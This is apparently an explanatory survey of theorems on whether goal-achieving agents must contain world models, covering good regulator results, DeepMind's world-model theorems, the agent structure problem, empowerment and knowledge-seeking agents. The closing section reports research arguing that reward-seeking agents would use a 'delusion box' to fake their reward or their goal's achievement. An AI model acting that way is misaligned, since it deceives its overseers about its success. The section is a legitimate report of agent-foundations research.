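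The policy for the corner also shows how an agent can use less information. In most cells, north and west are equally good, so a conventional method could choose either. Van Dijk's agent goes west with probability 5/8 and north with probability 3/8 in all these cells, so it doesn't need to tell them apart. He argues that evolution favours using less information because sensing and thinking use energy. The eye of a resting fly, for example, uses about a tenth of the fly's energy.

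Preferences matter in this calculation in a way they don't in the original theorem. Moving the reward more than triples the information the agent needs, even though the grid and the moves stay the same. However, relevant information is only the minimum needed for the task, and a particular agent could know much more.

*Goal directed optimisation requires information*, a 2026 post from Dovetail's research fellowship, is an attempt to stay closer to the Touchette-Lloyd theorem. In its example, a person can take an umbrella, leave it behind or stay at home, and succeeds by going out suitably equipped for the weather. Staying at home guarantees failure, so it removes all uncertainty about success without using any information. The original theorem therefore sets no minimum on the information used by a person who succeeds 99% of the time. But if the chance of rain is 50%, the same calculation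 as for the lamp shows that such a person must use at least 0.92 bits about the weather.

The post replaces entropy with the distance between the results and a goal distribution, and compares each policy with one that lacks the information but faces the same weather. This gives a useful lower bound in the umbrella case, though a correction term weakens it. The author used language models extensively for the proofs, so the proofs are worth checking independently.

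### The good regulator theorem

The abstract of *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) makes the stronger claim that any controller, or "regulator", that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system, meaning that the two have the same structure. In the paper's setting, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. Success means making the entropy of the outcome as low as possible.

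The theorem holds because an optimal regulator must produce a single outcome in each state. If it sometimes produced one outcome and sometimes another in the same state, it could make the outcome more predictable by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall. Several responses might produce that outcome, but choosing among them at random would make the regulator more complicated without improving the result. The simplest optimal regulator therefore always gives the same response to the same state.

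This means that the controller's response is a function of the system's state, and several states may share a response. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states the conclusion as "a homomorphic image", a version of the system that may leave out some or even all of the distinctions between its states. A machine that always presses a lamp's "on" button responds the same way whether the lamp is on or off, so it counts as a model of the lamp even though it ignores the lamp.

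Critics have objected to both "every" and "model" in the paper's title. The theorem covers only regulators without unnecessary complexity, so it doesn't apply to a machine that tosses a coin to decide which of two equally good buttons to press, even though that machine regulates just as well. Wentworth, in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), objects that "model" normally means something that reconstructs the values of a system's variables, and the theorem doesn't show that a regulator does this. He says the paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has seen in mathematics. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* calls the main result correct but trivial.

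These criticisms seem justified. The theorem shows that the simplest optimal regulator doesn't respond at random, which is much less than the title claims.

### Making the regulator remember

Wentworth's repair gives the regulator a reason to store information about the system. The regulator observes the system, perhaps incompletely, and must save what it learns in a limited memory before it receives one of many possible tasks. If the tasks are varied enough, the smallest memory that still allows the best possible performance must contain the probabilities of the system's possible states, given the regulator's observations. Such a memory is much closer to what people usually mean by a model.

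A controller may need to remember more if it learns its goal after observing the state. Suppose a machine sees three lamps with toggle buttons in the evening and must later make sure that a particular one is on, without looking again. If it knows from the start which lamp matters, it needs to remember only whether that lamp is on, which takes 1 bit. If it finds out at midnight, it has to remember the state of all three, which takes 3 bits. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends a simpler version of Wentworth's repair, in which the regulator's observation is imperfect, to outcomes that are partly random.

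The repair works because the regulator must be able to perform more than one task. A regulator with only one task can discard any information that task doesn't require, so the theorem doesn't imply that it contains a full model.

### A model that an observer can attribute

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a result that does apply to every good regulator, but with a different meaning of "model". They start with a set of acceptable conditions, such as a room temperature between 19 and 25 degrees. An agent is a good regulator if it and its environment can enter some set of joint states, all of them acceptable, and never leave it. The agent may sense only part of its environment.

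An observer can now treat each state of the agent as a belief. If the agent is in state $x$, it "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that can accompany $x$ in this collection. For the interpretation to be consistent, these beliefs must change reasonably. We work out where the agent's action would lead from each environment state it considers possible, then discard the results that don't match its next sensor reading. The agent's new belief must include all the remaining states.

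Virgo and colleagues prove that this condition holds exactly when the pair never leaves the collection. An observer can therefore always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about the environment, updating them correctly, and acting so that, according to those beliefs, conditions stay acceptable.

This applies even to the rule from the original lamp example, "put the switch up; if the lamp stays dark, put it down." Once the machine has settled, the switch is up only when the wiring is straight and down only when it is crossed. If we treat the wiring as part of the room's state, we can interpret "up" as the belief that the wiring is straight.

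But the fixed machine also qualifies, because the definition requires only that some starting conditions lead to success, and in a straight-wired room its lamp stays on. We can therefore interpret the machine as permanently believing that the wiring is straight. Virgo and colleagues discuss a similar case, a doorstop, which has only one internal state and so one unchanging belief. They accept that such models are trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change as the evidence comes in.

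They leave open how to measure the difference, but mutual information would be a natural choice. If the two wirings are equally likely, the final switch position of the machine that follows the short rule carries 1 bit of information about the wiring, while the fixed machine's carries none. Without some such measure, the theorem can't distinguish agents from doorstops, and Virgo and colleagues don't claim that it can. They say the observer must choose where the agent's boundary lies, what it is trying to do and how it is succeeding, so the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent.

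### Information about the state is not enough

A controller can have perfect information about the state and still use it badly. In the gentler string game, a player who sees all five digits and types the opposite of each uses 5 bits of information but doesn't reduce the entropy. To do better, the player has to know that a matching string produces 00000, which is knowledge of the dynamics that $I(X;A)$ doesn't measure.

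Suppose the machine controlling the toggle lamp has one button that toggles the lamp and another that does nothing, and someone swaps their functions without updating the machine. When the lamp is off, the machine presses what used to be the toggle button, and the lamp stays off. When the lamp is on, it presses the other button, which now turns the lamp off. The lamp always ends off, so the machine still uses 1 bit of information and still reduces the entropy by 1 bit. The theorem applies equally to this machine and to one that knows what the buttons do.

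Expected utility would reveal the mistake, because the lamp is never on. But relevant information doesn't measure knowledge of the dynamics either. Van Dijk's algorithm takes the effect of every action in every state as given and uses it to find the best policy. Relevant information therefore counts the agent's bits of information about its location, but not its knowledge of what "north" does.

One could make the arrangement of the buttons part of the state. If both the lamp and the arrangement are random, the starting entropy is 2 bits. A machine that always leaves the lamp on reduces this to 1 bit, so it must use at least 1 bit of information about the lamp and the buttons together. The theorem then covers one piece of the dynamics. But the machine also needs a rule for choosing a button from the two readings, and whoever designed it had to know what each button does under each arrangement.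 According to *Proof Explained*, finding a theorem that would detect knowledge of the dynamics is still an open problem.

Virgo and colleagues' result has a similar gap. Their observer uses the environment's actual dynamics to work out how the agent's beliefs should change. The same thermostat might keep either a flat or a greenhouse at an acceptable temperature, and an observer could interpret it as having a model of either one, even if it had never been in a greenhouse. The thermostat is the same in both, so the difference between the two models comes from the observer's description of the buildings. The world-model theorems instead concern recovering the dynamics from the choices an agent makes when given many different goals.

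## How much a goal-reaching agent must know about the dynamics

Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind connect an agent's success with its knowledge of the dynamics. One covers agents that keep making good decisions when their environment changes, and the other covers agents that can reach many goals in a fixed environment. In both cases, an observer can reconstruct how the environment works from enough of the agent's choices.

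### Agents that cope with changes

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a utility. An experimenter changes the environment in many ways, tells the agent about each change, and records its decisions.

For example, suppose a forecaster earns 1 for a correct forecast of "rain" or "dry" and 0 for a wrong one. The forecaster knows the chance of rain, $p$, but the experimenter doesn't. The experimenter announces that they will make it rain on a random fraction $q$ of days, without saying which, so the chance of rain becomes $q + (1-q)p$. A perfect forecaster switches from "dry" to "rain" when that chance reaches 1/2. If the forecaster switches at $q = 0.375$, $p$ must be 0.2.

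Announcements of this kind also show what the agent treats as a cause. A low barometer reading is a sign of rain but does not cause it. A good forecaster stops relying on the needle if someone jams it at "low", but would expect more rain if someone could lower the air pressure itself. A forecaster that does well after both changes must distinguish the pressure from the needle.

Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all environments of this kind, the optimal decisions after every such change determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables that affect the utility. If the decisions are slightly worse than optimal, a causal model reconstructed from them has errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall, and it may miss weak causal links. Conversely, they prove that an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions after any of these changes.

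Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that adapt, and the result relates how much a system can adapt to how much it must know. A system can respond to one change while knowing very little, but responding well to enough changes requires a causal model. However, the proof assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its utility. This assumption holds for forecasting but not for the lamp machines, which exist to change the lamp. The experimenter recovers a model of the agent's surroundings, but not of how its actions affect them. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up paper that, judging by its title, extends the result to decisions that do affect the variables that determine utility.

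### Agents that can reach many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents whose actions do change the environment. The dynamics are now a set of probabilities, and $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent always sees the state.
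- The probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and they never change.
- From any state, some sequence of actions can lead to any other state.

A simple goal is a set of states or actions that must occur now, at the next step, or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, whose depth is the number of goals in it. An agent may also have to complete any one of several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

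The agent is a deterministic goal-conditioned policy, which takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. It has a failure rate $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If the best policy would achieve a goal half the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.2 must achieve it at least 40% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume only this competence, and don't require the agent to satisfy any axioms about preferences.

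The theorem states that, for any $n$ greater than 1, the policy determines an estimate $\hat p$ of every transition probability $p$, with

$$\text{error in } \hat p \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}\;p\,(1-p)}$$

For small failure rates and deep goals, the error shrinks faster, roughly as $\delta/\sqrt{n}$ plus $1/n$.

An agent needs less knowledge to reach many goals than to cope with many changes in how its environment works. Suppose a lamp and a fan always start at the same moment because one drives the other. An agent that can predict when both will start can plan for any goal involving them without knowing which drives which. It needs to know which drives which only if somebody might cut the connection.

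### Finding a probability from a change of choice

The proof gives a procedure for inferring the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a worn button lights a dark lamp with probability 0.7, and a second button turns the lamp off. The agent can also show a green or a red signal, which has no effect on the lamp. An experimenter picks a number $k$ and gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can show green first and then have the lamp light at most $k$ times in ten presses of the worn button, or show red first and then have the lamp light more than $k$ times in ten presses.

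The machine can't influence how often the button works, so the goal amounts to a bet on how often it will, which the machine makes with its first signal. The binomial distribution gives the chances of each outcome.

| $k$ | Green wins (at most $k$ successes) | Red wins (more than $k$) | Better signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Red |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Green |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Green |

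The experimenter raises $k$ one step at a time and notes the value at which the machine first shows green. An optimal machine does so at 7, and 7 successes out of ten gives an estimate of 0.7. The proof of the general bound uses this estimate, while the published algorithm first subtracts half a success, which gives 0.65. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state produces a complete model of the dynamics.

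Ten trials give only a coarse estimate, because any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 would produce the same switch. Each trial adds two steps to the goal and the signal adds one, so this goal has a depth of 21. For an optimal machine, the theorem bounds the error at 0.14. With a thousand trials, the bound falls to 0.014.

An imperfect machine can still give the right answer. To show red at 7, it would have to choose an option with a 38% chance of success when one with 62% was available, and a machine with a failure rate below 0.38 can't do that. With a failure rate of 0.5, the switch could come at 6, 7 or 8. Greater depth makes up for poor performance. A machine that succeeds only a hundredth as often as the best possible machine, but on goals about a hundred times as deep, satisfies the same bound of 0.14.

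The machine may not know about rare events. If each press has a 1% chance of blowing a fuse, ten presses will most likely blow none, so the machine bets on "at most 0" from the start and the estimated chance is 0. A machine that doesn't know about the fuse would make the same bet.

### What the experiments measured

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents at each of several levels of experience, ranging from 500 to 10,000 observed random steps. They then recovered the probabilities with a simpler algorithm, in which the agent chooses between an unbroken run of successes and an unbroken run of failures. The table gives the average error.

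| Steps of experience | Goals of depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the conditions for the theorem's bound. The algorithm still worked well when the agents did well on average. Deeper goals helped at first but made little difference beyond a depth of 50. The remaining error probably comes from what the agents had learned, not from the method of extracting it.

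These agents had already learned a world model from the random steps and used it to plan, although the extraction algorithm used only their choices. The experiment is therefore a good test of the extraction procedure, but it doesn't test whether an agent built without a model acquires one as it becomes competent. The evidence for that claim is the theorem.

### Immediate goals and single goals

The theorem is uninformative for goals of depth 1, and a second result in the same paper shows why. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal for every goal it must achieve at the next step, its policy is compatible with any value from 0 to 1 for any individual transition probability. This is because any choice would be optimal if every action had the same effect, whatever that effect was.

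An agent that is optimal for immediate goals must know which action is better, but not how much better it is or how often it works. For example, if the agent puts the switch up when told to light the lamp, then "up" must be at least as likely as "down" to light it. If we also know that the wiring is either straight or crossed, we can infer which from the agent's choice.

Something similar is true of an agent with one permanent goal. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Harwood, Faustino and Altair that studies optimal agents of this kind. Suppose an environment has 20 states and 5 actions, exactly one action is best in each state, and each action is equally likely to be the best one. A policy that is optimal for that goal then carries $20 \log_2 5$, or about 46 bits, of information about the dynamics. A complete model of the environment lists up to 2,000 probabilities.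 Most of what an agent must know in the theorem comes from the number of goals it has to be ready for.

### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

The theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, with some loss of accuracy.

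Random choices matter because an agent can do fairly well in an either-or bet without knowing the odds. A machine that chooses green or red by a coin toss wins half the time, whatever the button's probability, so its failure rate is never above 0.5. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5. His bound is looser than the original theorem's, even for an optimal agent. With ten trials and a probability of 0.7, it allows an error of 0.32 instead of 0.14.

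His result for hidden states is that an experimenter can recover the transition probabilities from an agent's choices even if the agent can't tell any two states apart. A machine that can't see the lamp can press buttons at random until it has pressed the worn one in the dark ten times. This will happen eventually, though the machine won't know when it has, and the goal has no deadline. The machine's only real decision is the opening bet, which still depends on the 0.7.

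The result depends on stating the goals in terms of the actual states. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an agent that observes nothing can be optimal without knowing anything about the lamp. Cifuentes leaves open how much an experimenter could recover in less extreme cases. He also suggests the result might fail if agents had to reach their goals quickly, because moving at random would no longer be optimal.

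Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. In the original proof, "at most 7 successes in ten" combines 968 different orders of success and failure. He offers only a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures, as in the earlier experiments. If the button works with probability 0.7, an optimal machine chooses 33 successes in a row over 10 failures in a row, but chooses the 10 failures over 34 successes. These two choices show that the probability is between 0.697 and 0.701.

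The precision comes from comparing runs that each have a chance of less than one in 100,000. The failure rate is relative to the best possible chance of success, so an agent that almost always fails can still count as optimal. An agent built for practical tasks would have little reason to rank such unlikely runs correctly. The theorems would not apply to it, even if it knew a lot about the button.

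### Whether recoverable information counts as knowledge

One could object that the theorem shows only that a world model can be recovered from the agent's policy, not that the agent knows what the model contains. A scientist can recover past rainfall from a tree's rings, but the tree doesn't know how much it rained in 1850. Richens and colleagues claim that the policy encodes a world model, but they don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

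One good reply to the comparison with tree rings is that the information in a policy affects what the agent does and must be accurate for the agent to succeed. Another is that the information can't have come from the experimenter, who chooses which transition to ask about but doesn't know its probability. This is an advantage over some methods of finding world models in a neural network, which train a second network to read the first. With those methods, it can be unclear which network contains the model.

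But suppose a printed table for the worn button has a row for each $k$, with "red" up to 6 and "green" from 7 onwards, and instructions for pressing the buttons. An experimenter can recover the button's probability from this table as accurately as from an engineer who has studied the button. The engineer could also use the probability, 0.7, to calculate that lighting the lamp takes about 1.4 presses on average. The table contains neither that answer nor a method for calculating it.

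The table also doesn't adapt. If someone repairs the button so that it always works, the table still switches at 7. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the agent is whoever wrote the table. Adding a row for each announced repair would let the table pass the test for those repairs, so the test can't exclude a long enough table.

Part of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that people use the term for video generators, learned simulators and several other things, and that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model of the world. The table contains a world model if the term covers any information from which somebody could predict the dynamics. But the theorem doesn't show that every successful agent has a world model in the narrower sense of something it can consult when it faces a new kind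 of question.

Researchers also disagree about whether agents need models at all. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a machine can act intelligently by sensing and responding. Richens and colleagues conclude that every general agent must learn a model. Their theorem does rule out a general agent whose policy carries no information about the dynamics, but the proof relies on tasks in which the agent must commit to a choice before it can observe what happens.

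The short lamp rule, "up, and if the lamp stays dark, down", requires no advance knowledge of the wiring, because an agent following it can find out by trying, and a wrong first move does no harm. In the worn-button task, however, the machine has to show green or red before its first press. A machine that started out ignorant would bet badly for some values of $k$, however much it learned later. The theorem therefore concerns what an agent must know before it makes a choice it can't undo. Brooks's approach requires much less advance knowledge in an environment where mistakes are easy to undo.

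### Success without lasting preferences

The agent in the theorem receives its goals from outside, as the coin machine does. On one occasion it tries to make the lamp light at most seven times, and on another, more than seven. The theorem does not require it to favour light or darkness when it has not been given a goal.

A strong preference of its own would disqualify the agent. Suppose a machine likes lit lamps so much that it always bets on more successes. When $k$ is 9, this bet has a 3% chance of winning and the other has a 97% chance, so the machine's failure rate is at least 0.97. To meet a strict limit on failure, an agent has to pursue the goal it receives, whatever it might prefer.

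The agent still has a goal on each occasion, and the experimenter must know that goal to interpret the agent's signals. But, as with the coin machine, only the agent's knowledge carries over to the next occasion. For agents of this kind, the theorem supports the view that reliable success requires lasting knowledge but not lasting preferences.

The theorem also explains why a deluded agent can't be generally successful. Suppose a machine believes that the worn button works 30% of the time. It switches to green at 3, and when $k$ is 5 it takes a bet with a 15% chance of winning instead of one with an 85% chance. The algorithm recovers an accurate model when the agent actually succeeds. Richens and colleagues note that if we assume only that an agent does well by its own estimates, the same algorithm recovers those estimates, whether or not they are true, so here it would return 0.3.

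### The agent structure problem

Even if an agent needs information about the dynamics to succeed, it might not need an internal goal or any particular arrangement of parts. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, asked "does agent-like behavior imply agent-like architecture?" Researchers now call this the agent structure problem.

In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth (2022) hopes for a theorem showing that if a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states, it very probably contains a world model and a search process. The search process is a part that takes in a goal and returns a plan, and interacts with the rest of the system only in these two ways. The world model is also a separate part, which takes in observations and answers the search process's queries. The researcher Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 for a proof or disproof.

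Wentworth gives no credit for results that show only that a system behaves as if it had these parts. He also rejects solutions that assume the environment has no hidden state. The 2025 theorem meets neither requirement, since it concerns what information can be inferred from behaviour in a fully observed environment. Cifuentes's extension allows hidden states but still concerns only behaviour.

A commenter called Thane gives an informal argument for the conjecture. To control something far away, a system must control the chain of causes that leads there and cancel out everything else that might interfere. To do this, it must predict both the chain and the interference. An ordinary thermostat doesn't have to predict much, but one that could keep a room warm while a hostile civilization tried to cool it would need to understand its opponents very well. This is a strong reason to expect such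 a system to have some kind of knowledge, but a weaker one to expect a separate part that stores it.

### Lookup tables

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) proposes a framework in which such a theorem might be provable. Altair takes an agent's structure to consist of a world model, a planning module and a representation of values. One runs every policy from a class of policies in every environment from a class of environments, keeps only the policies that perform well, and asks how much agent structure those policies must have.

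One counterexample is a giant lookup table that lists an action for every possible sequence of observations. For any successful policy, there is a table that behaves identically but has no planning module and no representation of values.

Altair suggests excluding tables by limiting the length of a policy's description. If an agent makes one yes-or-no observation at each step, a table needs about a million rows to cover the twentieth step alone, and each further step doubles the number. A short policy that behaves the same way must compress the table somehow, and the hope is that the compression looks like an agent. Another option is to require success in a wider range of environments, since a finite table will eventually lack a needed row.

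The limit on length favours some separation between knowledge and goals. Suppose a lamp has ten colours and a switch with ten positions, wired in any order, and the machine must produce whichever colour somebody requests. A table with a row for each combination of wiring and request has more than 36 million rows. A machine that stores the wiring as a list of ten entries can follow one rule instead: find the requested colour in the list and move the switch to that position. The machine uses the list in the same way for every request, so the list is a world model in a fairly strict sense.

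The argument for a stored goal is much weaker. If the machine only ever has to produce red, its builder can install a sensor that detects which position leads to red, and the machine can move the switch there. It doesn't need to store "red" or compare it with other colours, because the builder's choice of sensor already determines which colour it produces. This machine is simpler than one with a separate goal, so a limit on length doesn't exclude it.

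A length limit also can't help in small cases. For the original lamp, a table with two rows ("if lit, leave the switch; if dark, move it") is shorter than any program with a model, a planner and a set of values. Altair accepts that environments have to be varied enough that such tricks fail. His example of a trick is keeping to the left-hand wall, which always leads to the exit in a maze without loops. He describes the framework as not yet even a conjecture, because most of its terms lack definitions, and says he would find a disproof as exciting as a proof.

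### Flint's objections

In the discussion of Wentworth's post, Flint describes an algorithm that plans well without storing its overall beliefs. It starts with a rough plan and repeatedly samples several possible models of the world. It scores each model by how well it fits the evidence, then adjusts the plan slightly to suit each one, adjusting it more for models with better scores.

For the lamp, suppose the evidence makes straight wiring nine times as likely as crossed. Each time the algorithm samples the straight wiring, it moves the plan a long way towards "up", and each time it samples the crossed wiring, it moves the plan a short way towards "down". It settles on "up" without ever storing "the wiring is probably straight". Flint claims that any agent that models the world and then plans, doing both by gradual improvement, has a tangled counterpart like this one, which reaches the same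 plan with more computation.

This is a good objection to the idea that every successful agent has a distinct store of beliefs. It is a weaker objection to world models in general, since the algorithm builds a model each time it samples one. The algorithm also needs some way of scoring plans, which serves as a goal. Flint thinks it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version has to keep modelling and planning separate. Such a proof would fit Altair's approach, with a limit on computation in place of the limit on length.

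Flint also looks for physical systems that steer the world without modelling it. The candidates are a nuclear bomb, which reliably transforms everything near it; a virus, which makes a whole population cough; and a computer with an automated exploit, which takes over thousands of others. Adam Jermyn replies that the bomb does the same thing whatever its surroundings, and that the virus and the exploit work only until people develop immunity or install a patch. None of them is robust in the way that an agent able to find a new exploit would be.

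Eigil Rischel adds that a computer is very unlikely to contain such an exploit unless somebody put it there, so the system includes the programmer, who has a world model. Flint answers that a random collection of atoms is even less likely to form a programmer. Flint seems right that improbability alone gives no reason to stop at the programmer. Jermyn's appeal to robustness is a better reply than Rischel's.

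Natural selection is harder to dismiss. A species can spread across a continent and reshape it, adapting to whatever it meets, and nobody in the discussion is sure whether to say evolution has a model and a plan. Flint describes an artificial version in which a computer sends out simple robots each day, records which ones collected the most of some resource, and sends out more like them the next day. If there is a model or a plan in this system, it is spread across the computer, the robots and the world.

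Engineers could speed this up by training a network to predict how well each design will do, then searching for the design with the best prediction. The system would then have a clear world model and planning process, but only because the engineers wanted it to improve faster. Flint suspects that this arrangement is one of several ways to organize information for action.

Wentworth replies that a physical counterexample could in principle be enough, but he would not be surprised if it only showed that the problem statement was missing a condition. He asks that a disproof rule out every claim basically like his. This is reasonable for a question that is still being formulated, but it makes the conjecture very hard to refute, because its defenders can respond to each counterexample by adding a condition.

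## Acting on knowledge of the dynamics with no goal supplied

An agent that can reach many different goals must know the dynamics, but somebody still has to give it a goal. If knowledge alone were enough, a system that knew the dynamics would shape its surroundings even when nobody had given it a goal. Several researchers have designed systems meant to do this. Each computes some quantity from the dynamics, such as the number of different results its actions could have, and acts to make that quantity large.

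### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, define empowerment as the amount of control an agent has over what it will later perceive. In the Touchette-Lloyd theorem, mutual information measures how much a controller's action reveals about the state before the action. Empowerment looks in the other direction and measures how much a later sensor reading $S_{t+n}$ could reveal about the $n$ actions that came before it:

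$$\text{empowerment} = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,S_{t+n})$$

The maximum covers every way of choosing the actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do, not what it actually does. If each sequence of actions fully determines its result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same sensor reading has zero empowerment.

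Suppose an agent on a grid senses its position and can move north, south, east or west. On an open square, the four moves lead to four different squares, so the agent's empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it is, so in a dead end it can only step out or stay, which gives 1 bit. A corner with two exits allows three outcomes, or about 1.6 bits. An agent that seeks empowerment will therefore leave dead ends and corners for open squares.

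Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for a grid on which the agent can also stand still. In five steps on an open grid, the agent can reach any of 61 squares, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits. A fixed box blocks some routes and lowers the value nearby to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push raises the value to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can then control the box's position as well as its own. An agent following this formula would approach a movable box and keep away from a fixed one. If someone glued the box to the floor and the agent found out, it would change its behaviour, which is what Kenton and colleagues require of an agent.

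The formula can also produce something like an instinct for survival. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating death as a state in which all actions have the same effect. Empowerment is zero in that state, so the agent has a reason to avoid predators without a separate goal of staying alive.

The lamp example is less encouraging. A machine that knows the wiring has 1 bit of empowerment whether the lamp is on or off, since it can produce either state next, so it has no reason to move the switch. If the two wirings are equally likely and the machine doesn't know which it has, either switch position gives an even chance of light. Trying the switch then reveals the wiring and raises the machine's empowerment from 0 to 1 bit. *Empowerment* (2005), by the same researchers, makes the general point that knowing more about the surroundings can increase empowerment. But after this one trial, the machine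 leaves the lamp in whatever state the trial produced. It would probably also repair a broken switch, but would then have no reason to use it.

### Causal entropic forces

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, start from physics. For each present state $x$, they consider all the paths a system might follow over the next $\tau$ seconds under random disturbances. The entropy of these paths, $S_c(x,\tau)$, is higher when the future is more varied. They then apply a force in the direction in which this entropy increases fastest:

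$$F = T_c\,\nabla_x S_c(x,\tau)$$

The experimenter chooses the horizon $\tau$ and the strength $T_c$.

In simulations, the force pushed a particle to the centre of its box. It also made a cart swing a hanging pole upright and keep it balanced. Wissner-Gross and Freer explain that more futures are open when the pole is upright, because the cart can then easily swing it to any other angle. In a third simulation, a disc too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, which released another disc trapped inside. In a fourth, two discs in separate compartments pulled both ends of a string at the same time and brought an object within reach.

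None of these simulations included a target such as "pole upright", but their settings mattered. The force had to be strong enough to lift the pole, and the horizon had to be longer than the pole would take to swing through half a circle under gravity. The force also depends on knowledge, because an ordinary cart isn't pushed by its possible futures and a program has to work them out. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that a physical agent could do this by sampling from a learned model of its world.

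Ball (2013), in *Stuck in the middle again*, thought a critical New Yorker article by Gary Marcus and Ernie Davis mainly targeted claims Wissner-Gross had made outside the paper, especially in a video for his start-up.

A more damaging objection, from Kappen (2013) in *Comment*, is that the force should be zero. If each step depends only on the present state and some noise, the path entropy is the sum of the entropy the noise adds at each step. When the noise is equally strong everywhere, as in these simulations, this sum is the same from every starting state, so there is no entropy difference to produce a force. Suppose a coin toss decides at each of ten steps whether to nudge the cart left or right, and everything else is deterministic. There are $2^{10}$ equally likely paths, so the path entropy is 10 bits whether the pole starts upright or hanging.

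Kappen allows that variables hidden from the calculation might explain the tool and string results, but not the particle or the pole. His argument leaves open why the simulated cart balanced its pole. One possibility is to measure the variety of states the system could end up in, instead of the variety of complete paths. That quantity can depend on the starting state, and it fits Wissner-Gross and Freer's verbal explanation better than their formula does. Researchers still use the original measure. *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) describes agents that estimate path entropy at their current location and follow its gradient, and cites a finding that populations of such agents organize themselves into spatial patterns.

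Another problem is that path entropy includes variety the agent can't control. Suppose the agent's four moves lead to four different squares in a calm hall, but in a windy hall a gust drops it on one of 16 squares at random, whatever it does. Over one step, path entropy is 4 bits in the windy hall and at most 2 in the calm one, while the agent's empowerment is 0 bits in the windy hall and 2 in the calm one. Path entropy therefore favours the hall where the agent has no control. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) connects the two approaches by describing one form of empowerment as a version of causal entropic forcing that discards the variety the agent doesn't control.

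### Seeking knowledge

Laurent Orseau proposed an agent that acts in order to learn. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, describes its goal as exploring its whole world in an optimal way, with no teacher. The agent considers many hypotheses about how its environment works and gives each one a weight, which is its probability given the evidence so far. In the later version of the design, the agent maximizes information gain, which is the fall in the entropy of these weights:

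$$\text{information gain} = H(\text{weights before}) - H(\text{weights after})$$

If the two lamp wirings are equally likely, an agent gains 1 bit by trying the switch and looking at the lamp. Even an agent that gave crossed wiring a one-in-a-million chance would expect to gain about 0.00002 bits, and would check if nothing else offered more. The deluded machine, which wanted light, didn't check because it valued the battery charge more than the answer. A knowledge-seeker doesn't value the charge unless it needs it for other experiments. Once it knows the wiring, though, it learns nothing more from trying the switch, so it doesn't matter to it whether the lamp is on.

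Orseau's first knowledge-seeking agent measured how surprising its observations were instead of how much it learned from them. This works in a deterministic environment, where only ignorance can cause surprise. But a fair coin yields 1 bit of surprise on every toss. Orseau said in a MIRI interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), that this agent might stare at a detuned television forever. The version that uses information gain learns nothing from a coin it already knows to be fair. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau et al., 2013) proves that this second agent doesn't treat noise as information, avoids traps it could never leave, and learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take.

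Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) compares a knowledge-seeking agent with three others, which seek rewards, a fixed goal and correct predictions. Each agent has a "delusion box", a device that can replace its sensory inputs with any signal it chooses. Ring and Orseau argue that the reward-seeker would use the box to give itself the maximum reward, and the goal-seeker would use it to show itself that the goal had been achieved. The prediction-seeker would replace its inputs with a simple repeating signal that it could always predict correctly. The knowledge-seeker would leave the box alone most of the time, since it can't learn anything from a signal it wrote itself. The arguments concern ideal agents with unlimited computing power, and Ring and Orseau don't present all of them as proofs.

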